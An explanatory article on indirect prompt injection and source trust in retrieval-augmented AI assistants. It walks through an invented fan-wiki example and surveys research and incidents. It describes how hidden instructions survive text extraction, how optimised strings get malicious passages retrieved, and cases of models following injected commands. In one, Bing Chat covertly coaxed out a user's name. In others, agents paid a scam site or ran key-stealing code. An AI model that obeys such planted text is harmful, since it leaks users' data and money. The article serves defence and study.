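# Prompt injection and source trust when AI systems answer from web and fan pages

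## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and what can go wrong when it reads web and fan pages?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. Without them, the model has only what it learned in training, which stops at some date. It has no access to yesterday's news or a company's private files, and it often invents an answer when it lacks the knowledge. Developers could retrain the model, but that requires access to its weights and can degrade what it already did well. RAG leaves the model unchanged and supplies the missing text when the question is asked. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, calls RAG the default way of adapting a model to knowledge that its parameters do not hold.

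The retriever is the part of the system that selects the documents. The generator is the language model that reads the question together with the selected text and writes the answer. When the text comes from the open web, it was written by strangers and may contain false statements or instructions. The model sometimes repeats the false statements, and it sometimes follows the instructions as though the user had typed them. Fan pages, which enthusiasts make about a work, a person or a team, carry both risks, since many of them let any visitor edit and some are entirely fiction. But they are often the best source on a minor character or a cancelled tour.

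An invented example shows both dangers. In December 2026, a user asks an assistant with web search, email and calendar access whether the sequel to a film called *The Salt Lantern* is out, and asks it to note the date. The search finds three pages. The studio's own page lists a cinema release on 18 June 2027. A news report from October gives the same date and explains that the studio had first planned a spring release. The third page is from a wiki where fans write about sequels they have made up, and it lists a release on 6 November 2026, along with a cast and plot. Someone has also hidden an instruction in that page's code, where human visitors won't see it, for AI systems to send the user's recent emails to an outside address. The assistant should tell the user that the film is not out yet, add the 18 June 2027 release to the calendar, and send no emails.

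### How a web page reaches the model

The process starts with a search or a direct request for a page. In a fixed pipeline, the designer decides in advance when this happens. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the model decides as it runs whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, Claude models decide from the conversation when to fetch a web page, and the tool then retrieves the page's full text.

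A page arrives as code, which a program must convert to plain text. That text can differ considerably from what a person sees in a browser. Anthropic's tool does not support pages that JavaScript builds in the browser, so a date that appears on the screen may be missing from the text. The text may also include words that the page's styling hides from visitors, because the program works from the code rather than the displayed page.

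Many systems next cut long documents into passages, which is called chunking. The simplest method uses passages of a fixed length with some overlap, but Tang and colleagues object that this splits ideas in the middle. On a fan page, it can do more harm by separating a claim from the notice that it is fictional. If the page has a notice at the top that everything on the wiki is invented, and a release date in a box further down, the two may end up in different passages, and the system may retrieve the date without the notice.

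The retriever then ranks the passages against the question. Sparse retrieval matches exact words, so it handles names and identifiers well but misses paraphrases. In dense retrieval, an encoder turns the question *q* and each passage *p* into lists of numbers, *e(q)* and *e(p)*, and the system scores the pair by the inner product, *e(q) · e(p)*. Texts close in meaning score high even when they share few words. A system can run both methods, merge the rankings, and have a reranking model reorder the best candidates. All these scores measure how well a passage fits the question, not whether it is true, and an invented entry with the film's title at the top and a line for the release date fits about as well as any passage could.

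Some systems clean up the retrieved passages before the model sees them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing duplicates, covering different aspects of the question and preferring recent or domain-relevant sources. Unlike the ranking scores, that last preference concerns the source itself. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool let the model write and run code to filter the search results before it reads them. The model can still receive a lot of text. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) describes a system whose developers split regulatory documents into passages of 500 to 800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and typically gave the model 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of the best matches, or about 20 to 50 passages, per question.

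The application then writes the prompt. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which compares ways to split documents, includes the template used in its experiments with GPT-5. The template starts with an instruction to answer from the context and to say when the context is insufficient. The retrieved passages come next, one after another, followed by the question.

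The model uses this text to generate either an answer, ideally with a citation for each claim, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that the surrounding application carries out, for instance to create a calendar entry with a given title and date. The application adds the tool's output to the conversation and runs the model again. The assistant with the film question may go through several of these rounds before it creates the calendar entry. The fan page's text remains in its input during those rounds, so the page can affect what the assistant does as well as what it writes.

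All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) that the application sets, and explains that the messages become a sequence of tokens before they enter the model. Labels for the roles can go into that sequence too, so the model may well have information about where a stretch of text came from. But it has no separate input that is reserved for instructions and closed to web text.

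The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command, because data and instructions share a channel in both. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C considers the comparison dangerous. Database programmers can separate commands from data completely with parameterised queries, but David C sees no equivalent separation to enforce in a language model, which only predicts the next token from the text so far. Their practical advice is similar. NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors will produce malicious output, and David C recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

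### Injection, poisoning and honest error

NIST's glossary defines *prompt injection* as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who may have no access to the system puts instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them even though they did not come from its user or operator. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. NIST points out that the person harmed is often the user, as in the film case, where the emails at risk belong to the person who asked the question.

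Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the word for inducing a model to violate its safety policies. An injection may have that aim, but it may instead aim to leak data or misuse a tool, and the request can look harmless because an action such as sending an email violates no safety policy.

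Poisoning means placing documents where a retriever will find them in order to change the system's answers. The word also covers tampering with a model's training data. NIST classifies the poisoning of a RAG system's documents as indirect prompt injection, and cites research in which one crafted document was enough to serve several of an attacker's goals. It is still useful to distinguish poisoning from prompt injection, because a poisoned page can change an answer with a plausible false sentence, without giving the model any instructions.

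Most false statements on the web have no such purpose. An editor misremembers a date, a studio moves a release and nobody updates the page, or a fan writes a story and an AI system takes it for news. These are honest errors in the sense that nobody meant to mislead the AI system. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, use "disinformation" for deliberate deception and "misinformation" for any false or misleading information, whatever the intent. Misinformation in this sense includes both planted falsehoods and honest errors.

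Their study gives some idea of how often doubtful sources turn up without a staged attack. Five experts reviewed answers to questions about the European Union, generated by a system built for an Icelandic public information service. In 65 of the 187 web-search answers (35%), the experts flagged at least one cited source, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. When the system answered from a vetted archive, they flagged far fewer sources, all for being out of date. A web answer's fluency and fit to the question did not indicate whether its sources were bad. The 35% figure should not be applied to questions about film dates, because a heated political topic in a language with about 370,000 speakers is a hard test. But film-date answers that rest on bad sources probably also show no outward sign of it.

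In the *Salt Lantern* case, the hidden passage is an indirect prompt injection, while the false date is an honest error because its author was writing fiction on a site for fiction. If somebody had put the same date there to fool AI assistants, it would count as poisoning, even though the words on the page and the wrong answer would be the same. A system that must respond within seconds usually cannot establish intent, so a workable defence cannot depend on knowing it.

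### Authority to instruct and evidential weight

These definitions rest on two separate questions about any piece of text. The first is whether it may direct what the system does, which is its authority to instruct. The second is how far a statement in it should change the answer to a factual question, which is its evidential weight.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that Claude should treat instructions inside search results, documents and tool outputs as information rather than commands, however reliable the source. Claude should also be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites, though it may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool.

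The studio's page deserves more weight on the release date than anything else in the search results, but it has no authority to instruct the assistant. If the page told visitors to add the film to their calendars, the assistant would still create the entry only because the user had asked for one. The user can order a calendar entry but may be wrong that the film came out in November.

An assistant can get either question right and still get the other wrong. It might ignore the hidden passage but still tell the user that the film has been out for a month. Another assistant might judge the fan page unreliable and use the studio's date, but still send the emails.

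OpenAI gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default, but lets a user grant them some. For example, someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the instruction files in the project. OpenAI also tells the model not to trust an arbitrary web page at all. That is a sound rule for handling instructions on the page, but applying it to evidence would make web search pointless. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe a better approach, in which untrusted text may supply evidence, a draft or a candidate plan, while application logic checks whether any requested action falls within the task.

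Evidence on a page can also lead the assistant to act, even if the page contains no instructions. If the assistant accepts 6 November, it will put the wrong date in the calendar, because the user asked it to add the date. Refusing to follow instructions from web pages stops the emails but does not prevent this mistake.

### The kinds of fan page

How much weight a fan page deserves depends first on what kind of page it is. Canon is what the official works of a fictional world establish, as opposed to what fans have invented.

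| Kind of page | Who can change it | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki that documents canon, such as Memory Alpha for *Star Trek* | Usually any registered user, sometimes any visitor; volunteer administrators undo bad edits and lock disputed pages | Plots, characters and episode order, often with references to the official works | Unreleased works, where rumour tends to fill the gaps |
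| Wiki for invented sequels and series | Usually any registered user, though custom often leaves an entry to the fan who started it | What fans imagine | Any fact about a real release |
| Collaborative fiction, such as the SCP Foundation's mock case files | Members of the site; readers vote, and staff can delete entries with low scores | The stories themselves | Claims about the real world |
| Personal fan site | Its owner | Patiently collected detail, such as tour dates or scans of old interviews | Recent news, if the owner has lost interest |
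| Fan account on social media | The account holder, while other users can add replies | Speed, and links to official announcements | Dates without a link; parody and impersonation are common |

A wiki of invented sequels can look like a wiki that documents canon. Both may run on the same software, with the same sidebar box for director, cast and release date. A human visitor can go by the site's name and perhaps a banner, but an extracted passage may include neither. This is one reason AI answers have reported fan fiction as fact. Reliability also varies within a single site. The editors of a canon wiki may have checked every scene of the first film against the film itself, but have only gossip to work from when they write about the next one.

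Who can edit a page affects the risk of injection as well as the page's accuracy. Strangers can add hidden passages to an open wiki, and the volunteers who review recent changes are mostly looking for vandalism that readers would notice. A personal site is harder to tamper with while its owner maintains it, unless it has a guestbook or a comment section. If the domain name lapses, someone else can buy it. NIST describes attackers who might buy domains listed in training datasets and replace the content, and the same tactic would work against a retriever still set to trust the old address.

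## How does text on a web page become an instruction to the model?

The hidden passage on the *Salt Lantern* fan page can do harm only if it remains in the text after the page's code is converted, the retriever selects it, and the model acts on it. Most injections on the web today would fail at one of these steps, often because their writers made little effort.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first full account of the problem. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when an application fetches outside text, whoever wrote that text can also give the model instructions. They compared processing such text to running a stranger's program. They tested the attack on mock assistants built with OpenAI's models and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4.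 Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers wrote instructions into code comments on local pages, opened the pages, and chatted as an ordinary user would.

In one session, the injected text gave Bing Chat the goal of getting the user's real name without arousing suspicion, but left the model to work out how to persuade the user. When the user asked about the next day's weather, Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. It learned that the user was a journalist and eventually offered a link that contained the user's name in scrambled form.

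Greshake and colleagues also noticed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but complied when the same kind of text came from a web page. In most cases, the model kept following the injected instructions for the rest of the conversation. These demonstrations did not include success rates, and the model they used is long obsolete. The explanation that the model did not keep data and instructions apart has held up better than the specific results.

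### Why the model has no built-in boundary

A model receives its whole prompt as a single sequence of tokens, but this only partly explains why it may follow instructions in web text. People also read facts and orders in the same alphabet, and they rarely mistake a quoted command for one addressed to them. The rest of the explanation is how models learn to follow instructions. Developers first train a model to continue text, then train it further on examples in which a good continuation fulfills a request. Neither stage produces a separate part for carrying out commands that an engineer could disconnect from web pages. The same network computes each next token from everything before it. An imperative sentence makes compliant text more likely, and can do so from any position in the prompt.

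Role labels help because a model can learn to give less weight to instructions in a tool's output than to instructions from the user. But this is only a tendency, and the model may still follow text in a tool's output that sounds urgent, claims to come from the developer or fits the task at hand.

A developer cannot stop retrieved text from influencing the output without defeating the purpose of retrieving it. For example, someone who asks how to install a program wants the assistant to use the steps on the project's website, and those steps are commands.

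Text can also steer a model without giving it an order. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes how the security company Tracebit tested this as a defense. Tracebit planted a short text among decoy credentials in a mock corporate network, worded to set off the safety training of any AI agent that broke in. Agents running on five models completed at least one line of attack in 91% of runs without the text and in 15% with it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it.

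### Surviving the conversion to text

A browser shows only part of what a server sends, and the rest has plenty of room for instructions. The counts below come from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, for which Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) gathered 15,387 injections from live websites and recorded where each one was.

| Where the text is | Injections found | When it can reach a model |
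|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers, the technical fields a server sends ahead of a page | 7,887 | Only if the fetch tool passes headers on |
| Elements of the page itself, mostly hidden by styling | 4,608 | After almost any conversion that works from the code |
| Structured data, mostly written for search engines | 1,996 | If the tool passes on raw code or reads these fields |
| Comments in the code | 675 | If the tool passes on raw code |
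| Page titles and other metadata | 221 | Depends on the tool, though titles usually get through |

Khodayari and colleagues classed 87% of the injections as invisible to readers. Some were in headers, comments or structured data, which never appear on the screen. To check the injections in the page itself, the researchers loaded each page in a browser in January 2026. Styling hid 2,703 of these injections, a visitor could have read only 236, and most of the others had disappeared since the crawl. A cleaning step can look for the most common hiding methods, which were text in nearly the same colour as its background, text behind another element, and text outside the visible part of the window.

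*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes scripts that assemble instructions in the browser after the page loads. A simple fetch tool never receives this text, but an agent that operates a real browser may. Attackers who don't know which tool will visit can try several methods at once. Unit 42 found one page with 24 injection attempts, concealed in different ways, so a filter would have had to catch all of them to block the instruction.

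Headers come first in the table, but a fetch tool that returns only the page omits them. Header injections also look much rarer in another survey. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) scanned the headers of 217 million web responses for the security company Signals Corps. She found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. According to Human Coders News' *Prompt injection via les en-têtes HTTP* (2026), most of these headers point to an llms.txt file, which gives guidance to AI systems, or to a server with tools that agents can use. Signals Corps then read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

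Part of the gap between 7,887 and 30 probably comes from how the researchers searched and counted. Khodayari and colleagues counted a header once for every page that carried it, so one setting on one server could add hundreds to the count. They also found most of the affected hosts by searching Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, for the suspicious phrases. At most 285 of their 1,640 hosts with header injections came from their general sample of the web.

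### Being retrieved

Text that survives conversion must still be selected for the prompt. Much early research skipped this step by putting the malicious text straight into the model's input or having the user ask for the email that contained it. Chang, Bao and colleagues tested this selection step directly in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026).

They studied dense retrieval with cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the two vectors divided by their lengths:

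cos(*q*, *p*) = *e(q)* · *e(p)* / (‖*e(q)*‖ ‖*e(p)*‖)

Suppose the retriever returns the *k* best passages. Let *τₖ* be the similarity between the question and the *k*-th best legitimate passage. An injected passage *p* gets in when

cos(*q*, *p*) > *τₖ*.

The condition doesn't depend directly on the size of the collection, only on how good the best few competitors are.

Chang and colleagues used 11 collections from the retrieval benchmark BEIR, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they sampled 100 questions, added one malicious document per question, and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. The malicious text alone never reached the top five in any collection. A demand that a model ignore its other sources is unrelated to what people ask about, so its vector lies far from the vectors of their questions. Copying the question into the document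 helped, but the success rate reached only about 20% in ArguAna, a collection of long arguments.

The researchers then used a program to find a short string of words that, placed in front of the malicious text, raised its similarity to the question. Retrieval became nearly certain in seven collections. The rate was lower for ArguAna and MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, though longer strings generally raised it above 80%. The researchers also tested eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Voyage AI, but only on a collection of finance questions, where the retrieval rate was close to 100% across the eight. The attack cost only about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model.

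Collections were harder to attack when their legitimate passages closely matched the question. In NFCorpus, a medical collection where every attack succeeded, the fifth-best legitimate document had an average similarity of 0.64 to the question. In MS MARCO, that figure was 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and 0.82 for those where it failed. By the same reasoning, a question about a minor character who is covered by one good web page and some forum chatter would be easier to attack than a question about the lead actor.

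The finding that unoptimised text was never retrieved applies to malicious text that stands alone. The hidden passage on the *Salt Lantern* page is surrounded by sentences about a sequel, its cast and its release, which already match the question. If the system fetches whole pages, the model receives the instruction with the rest of the page. If the system splits pages into passages, the model receives the instruction whenever it shares a passage with enough relevant text. Open wikis are therefore useful to attackers, who can edit a page that already ranks well and don't need to optimise the text they add.

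### From test collections to web search

Chang and colleagues did not test a commercial search engine, and their attack exploits ranking by embedding vectors. Commercial engines also weigh matching words, links from other sites, a site's reputation and the age of a page, and they filter out pages built only to rank. Adding words that shift a page's vector does little to help with any of these. The attacker would also have to know or guess which embedding model the engine uses. Text optimised on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached the top five only 10% of the time when the retriever used OpenAI's model, although text optimised on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. The researchers also did not test systems that combine dense retrieval with word matching or rerank the results, and they say such systems might weaken the attack.

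Their near-perfect rates therefore apply to systems that search by embeddings alone through a collection that outsiders can add to. An AI search box on a fan wiki could be one, and so could an assistant that searches a user's inbox. The same weakness can also appear after an ordinary web search, because some assistants fetch a few pages, split them, and use embeddings to choose the passages that the model will read. The search engine's other signals play no part at that stage, so an injected passage competes only with the text of those few pages.

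To get their pages into web search results, attackers can use an older method, search engine optimisation (SEO), which means building pages and links so that a site ranks higher. Greshake and colleagues named SEO as a likely route for prompt injection in 2023, and criminals were using it that way by 2026.

### Being obeyed

To test how models respond to real injections, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct ones from their collection, along with the pages that contained them. They gave 13 models each page in four formats and asked for a summary: plain text, HTML, the server's raw response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. They checked the answers from all 5,200 runs by hand. The last column of this table is derived from the two before it.

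| What the model received | Runs in which it obeyed | Runs that failed | Obeyed, as a share of runs that did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Page snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Across all formats, the models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The researchers attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of the HTML styling. In HTML, the passage on the fan page sits inside an element styled to be invisible, and a model that reads the code can take this as a sign that something is wrong. After conversion to plain text, the passage appears as an ordinary paragraph below the cast list, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest of the page.

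HTML and raw responses were often too long for the model to take in, and the run then failed without a usable answer. A failed run counts as one in which the model did not follow the injected instruction, so failures make a format look safer than it is. Excluding them raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to 1.4%, still far below the rate for plain text. But the true rate for HTML may be higher still, because the small models that were most likely to fail on long inputs were also the most likely to follow injected instructions. The snapshot is a better comparison because few of its runs failed, and its rate was also about 1%.

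The formats also differ in whether they contain the injection. An instruction in a header can appear only in the raw response, and conversion to plain text normally drops comments. Some of the plain-text runs therefore probably contained no injection, in which case 3.9% understates how often models follow the injections that reach them. A snapshot may also leave out some text that the page hides, in which case the low rate is partly due to missing injections and not only to the model ignoring them.

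Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed 8% of injections in plain text, while the groups of larger models followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The 13 models included GPT-5.4 but also some much older open models, so the averages don't represent the current frontier. The two closed models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by warning about the page and then switching to German.

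These rates are far lower than those of Chang and colleagues, who found that a single retrieved document could make most of 11 open models give a fixed answer nearly every time. The models in that experiment were mostly small, but the wording of the injected text probably matters more. Chang and colleagues wrote theirs for the task and presented it as the one verified answer to the user's question, whereas most injections on real web pages are instructions to do something absurd, such as put a list of random numbers in the middle of a summary. The task differs too, because a model summarising a page describes what is there, while a model answering a question uses the page as a source for its answer. The 1% to 4% is a fair estimate for the crude text now on the web, but it may be too low for an attacker who knows what the assistant will be asked.

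The design of the application also affects whether an injected instruction leads to an action. Chang and colleagues placed one malicious email in a real company's archive and had AI agents answer ordinary questions about the mail. The email was designed to get the agents to run a program that copies the user's secret login keys. A single GPT-4o agent ran the program in 2% to 4% of trials, but when several shared the work, the rate rose to as much as 80%. The researchers suggest that the agent that ran the program had received it from another agent and had seen neither the email nor the user's question, so it had no reason to be suspicious. GPT-4o is an old model, but agents now commonly hand work to one another, and the record of where a piece of text came from can get lost in the same way with a newer model.

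### How common injections are, and who writes them

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about 8 pages per million) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). Another 3,312 injections came from targeted searches of Censys and Shodan. The full set of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages is useful for describing what injections look like, but only the Common Crawl results can give a rate, because the other searches were targeted.

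Most of these texts are copies. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, of which 54 cover 95% of cases. The most common is a request for random numbers, which appears 3,504 times. In the Common Crawl part, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections. Another 18% came in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job adverts, and less than 2% came from visitors, for example in comments. The low share from visitors is mildly good news for fan wikis, where the worry is a stranger's edit, but it may only mean that few people have tried. Injections tend to stay once they are in place. Of the pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained one then.

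The injections vary more in purpose than in wording, and some have several purposes. More than half are meant to spoil the output of whatever AI system reads the page. About 4,100 are notices telling AI companies not to reuse personal details or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 are traps that reveal automated visitors, such as a line in a job advert that exposes applications written by AI. About 1,500 promote a product, site or person. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets. A large share are therefore protests or precautions by people who don't want machines on their pages, and aren't aimed at the user whose assistant happens to read one.

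In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl. It searched for stock phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each one fitted the page around it, and had people check the results. Most of the first matches were harmless, because papers and blog posts about prompt injection are full of examples. The genuine ones included pranks, such as an invisible request that AI assistants change their tone, and what Google calls helpful guidance, in which site owners ask AI summaries to include some context. Unit 42 opens its own report with a similar note, asking AI agents to treat its examples as educational. Other sites tried to get AI systems to recommend their business, or tried to keep them away. One lured AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

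Google counts data theft and destruction as malicious, and found few sophisticated attempts at either. A typical destructive attempt would delete the files on the user's machine if an agent ran it, which Google thought unlikely. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600, and two measurements three months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

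The security company Forcepoint released findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two pages from Forcepoint's report. One contained a complete PayPal transaction for an agent to carry out, and the other steered payments to a donation link. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint suspected organised tooling because it saw the same templates on several domains.

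### Criminal campaigns

Better organised cases soon followed. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation site for a Python library, built to rank high in programmers' searches. The site used text outside the visible page, repeated in the structured data, to tell AI agents that buying a $3 licence would fix an error. The same operator had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites, some with names suggesting a runners' blog and a restaurant booking service.

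The security company Zscaler then sent its own agent to the site, with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models from Meta, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. That is a much higher share than in the summarisation runs, and the request was more plausible, since a programmer's assistant may well need a licence key. The operator's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but it is unclear whether any of it came from real agents. The payments were larger than the site asked for, so they may have come from an earlier fraud.

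Zscaler also found a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address. The page contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official site and rank it first, with no demand for payment. The injection was therefore an attempt to change how much weight the systems gave the page as evidence. Two of the 26 models accepted the copy as genuine. GPT-5.4 did so when it saw the copy among other web pages but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw the copy alone. No model was fooled when the official site was there for comparison. A film assistant should likewise be harder to fool if the studio's page is among its results, which its designers can arrange.

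Unit 42 reports an earlier case from December 2025, in which the page with 24 injection attempts advertised "military" sunglasses at a fake discount. Hidden text on the page instructed AI ad checkers to approve the scam. Unit 42 knows of no deployed system that approved it. The team also found a site that impersonated a betting company and recommended itself to AI systems in visible text at the foot of the page, where few people look.

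### What the surveys miss

Both Common Crawl studies began with lists of known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues used 3,963 phrases, many of which tell a model to drop its earlier instructions. They found that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task, which is largely what a search for such phrases would find. This kind of search would probably miss instructions that read like ordinary advice, are written in Finnish, or appear inside an image. It would also miss a false release date, which contains no instruction but may be the more likely danger on a fan page.

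Common Crawl's archive also leaves out sites that require a login or block crawlers, which excludes most social media and therefore most fan accounts. Google says researchers have seen injections on social media and that it will study them separately.

A server can also send different content to different visitors. ilsoftware.it describes an experiment in which Signals Corps set up a server that recognised an AI agent from its request and sent it a malicious instruction in a header. Everyone else received the same page without the instruction, so neither a crawler nor a user who opened the page to check would find it.

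The surveys count text on pages, and the figures on how often models obey injected instructions come from experiments. Nobody has published a count of how often assistants in everyday use encounter an injection and act on it. The best evidence would be the assistants' own records of the pages they read and the tools they called, which the companies that run them hold.

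## What can be removed from a page before the model reads it?

An application can delete text from a page, or leave out whole passages, before it writes the prompt. Text that never reaches the model cannot influence it, so stopping the hidden passage on the *Salt Lantern* fan page at this stage takes few resources. But it is hard to delete that passage without also deleting the cast list or the notice that the film is invented.

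### Why text extractors keep hidden text

A text extractor is a program that converts a page to plain text. To see what gets through, Saxton (2026, *Hidden prompts in web content*) published a fake council page about bin collections, with six instructions for AI assistants in it. One was a visible note. The others were in a code comment, a block hidden by the page's styling, white text on a white background, an image's alternative text, and an element one pixel wide. Four of the six reached the model looking like ordinary text.

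The extractor keeps all text between a page's tags and ignores styling, so it keeps white text just as it keeps black. It removed the comment and the alternative text only because neither counts as text between tags. Saxton's assistant gave the correct prices and ignored all four instructions because of the model, not the extractor.

Some extractors also discard menus and other boilerplate, but they remove little of what visitors post. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested this by replacing real comments on saved pages with planted ones, then running the pages through an extractor that developers use to prepare training data. The extractor kept about 72% of the planted comments.

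Extractors can also drop text that matters. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes programs that read only the main body of a Word file and skip its footers, footnotes and text boxes. In one example, the model's summary of a manual left out the pressure limit. A fan wiki's "everything here is invented" notice could be lost the same way if it is in the footer.

### Cleaning the page

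The most obvious step is to drop elements that a visitor can't see. A page's styling often comes from a separate file, so the program has to work out how each element will look. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a defence built into a browser that reads each element's computed style, including its opacity and stacking order. The prototype concentrates on opacity and font size. It doesn't calculate contrast, although text in nearly the same colour as its background was the most common disguise that Khodayari and colleagues found.

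Removing low-contrast text can also remove legitimate content. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as hidden when its contrast with the background fell below 4.5 to 1, which is also the minimum that web accessibility guidelines set for ordinary text. A cleaner with this threshold would delete the pale grey captions found on many sites. Pages also hide text for good reasons. Fan wikis collapse spoilers and long cast lists until the reader clicks, so a cleaner that removes everything not on display could remove the answer the user needs.

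*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) renders a document as an image, crops it to the area where a piece of text should appear, and runs optical character recognition on the crop. It treats words that are in the code but not in the image as hidden, so it doesn't need a separate rule for each way of hiding text. It found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents that Murray built to test it, and its false-alarm rate on a larger collection was about 0.092%, or one document in 1,100. To save time, it checks only text that resembles phrases on a list of suspicious ones, so it would miss a hidden false release date.

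A cleaner can also strip attributes, which are pieces of text attached to an element. Alternative text describes an image to people who can't see it, and ARIA labels name buttons and other controls for screen readers. Some conversions pass both to the model. An assistant that only answers questions usually doesn't need ARIA labels, but alternative text is sometimes the only place where the date on a film poster appears as text.

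Text can be disguised with zero-width characters, or with characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes. Either can make a filter miss a phrase that the model can still read. A standard Unicode normalisation called NFKC converts variant forms, such as full-width letters, to the usual ones. It doesn't remove zero-width characters or replace a Cyrillic "а" with the Latin letter, so those need separate rules. The rule for zero-width characters needs exceptions, because Persian spelling and some emoji depend on these characters.

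The cleaner should keep some of the page's structure. In the summarisation tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed injections more often in plain text than in a structured snapshot. Even after the hidden text is gone, headings and labels can show the model that a paragraph is a visitor's comment and not part of the article. Full HTML keeps all of this structure but is often too long, so a snapshot or Markdown with headings is probably the better compromise.

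### What cleaning achieved in OpenRAG-Soc

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured several of these steps on OpenRAG-Soc, their benchmark of 6,200 social-media-style pages. The pages hide instructions in five kinds of place, and each has a control version. About 200 more pages test PDF and SVG files. The system retrieved passages by word matching or dense retrieval, usually five per question, and passed them to one of four open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 14B.

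Guo and Wei tested three defences. Sanitising removes hidden elements and risky attributes, normalising cleans up the Unicode, and a citation rule requires the model to cite a retrieved passage in every sentence of its answer and rewrite any sentence without a citation. The table shows how often the models followed the injected instruction.

| Hiding place | Pages | No defence | Sanitising | Normalising | All three |
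|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 1,330 | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 1,280 | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text | 1,280 | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 980 | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 1,330 | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Even in the "no defence" column, every prompt told the model not to follow instructions in the retrieved text. The models still followed about a quarter of those instructions.

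Sanitising and normalising each worked against the disguises they were designed for and did almost nothing against others. After sanitising, attacks using hidden elements still succeeded 12.3% of the time, perhaps partly because about half the pages in the benchmark were variants with visible text, which a sanitiser is supposed to keep. Neither step made much difference to attacks using ARIA labels, but their success rate fell to 5.1% with all three defences, so the citation rule probably accounts for most of that drop.

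The citation rule works because a sentence written because of an injected command usually has no passage to support it. If the fan page told the model to recommend a ticket shop, the model would need a source for the recommendation. But the rule checks only that a source exists, so the false 6 November date would pass with a citation to the fan page. The rule also covers only the sentences of an answer, so it wouldn't stop a tool call that sends the user's emails.

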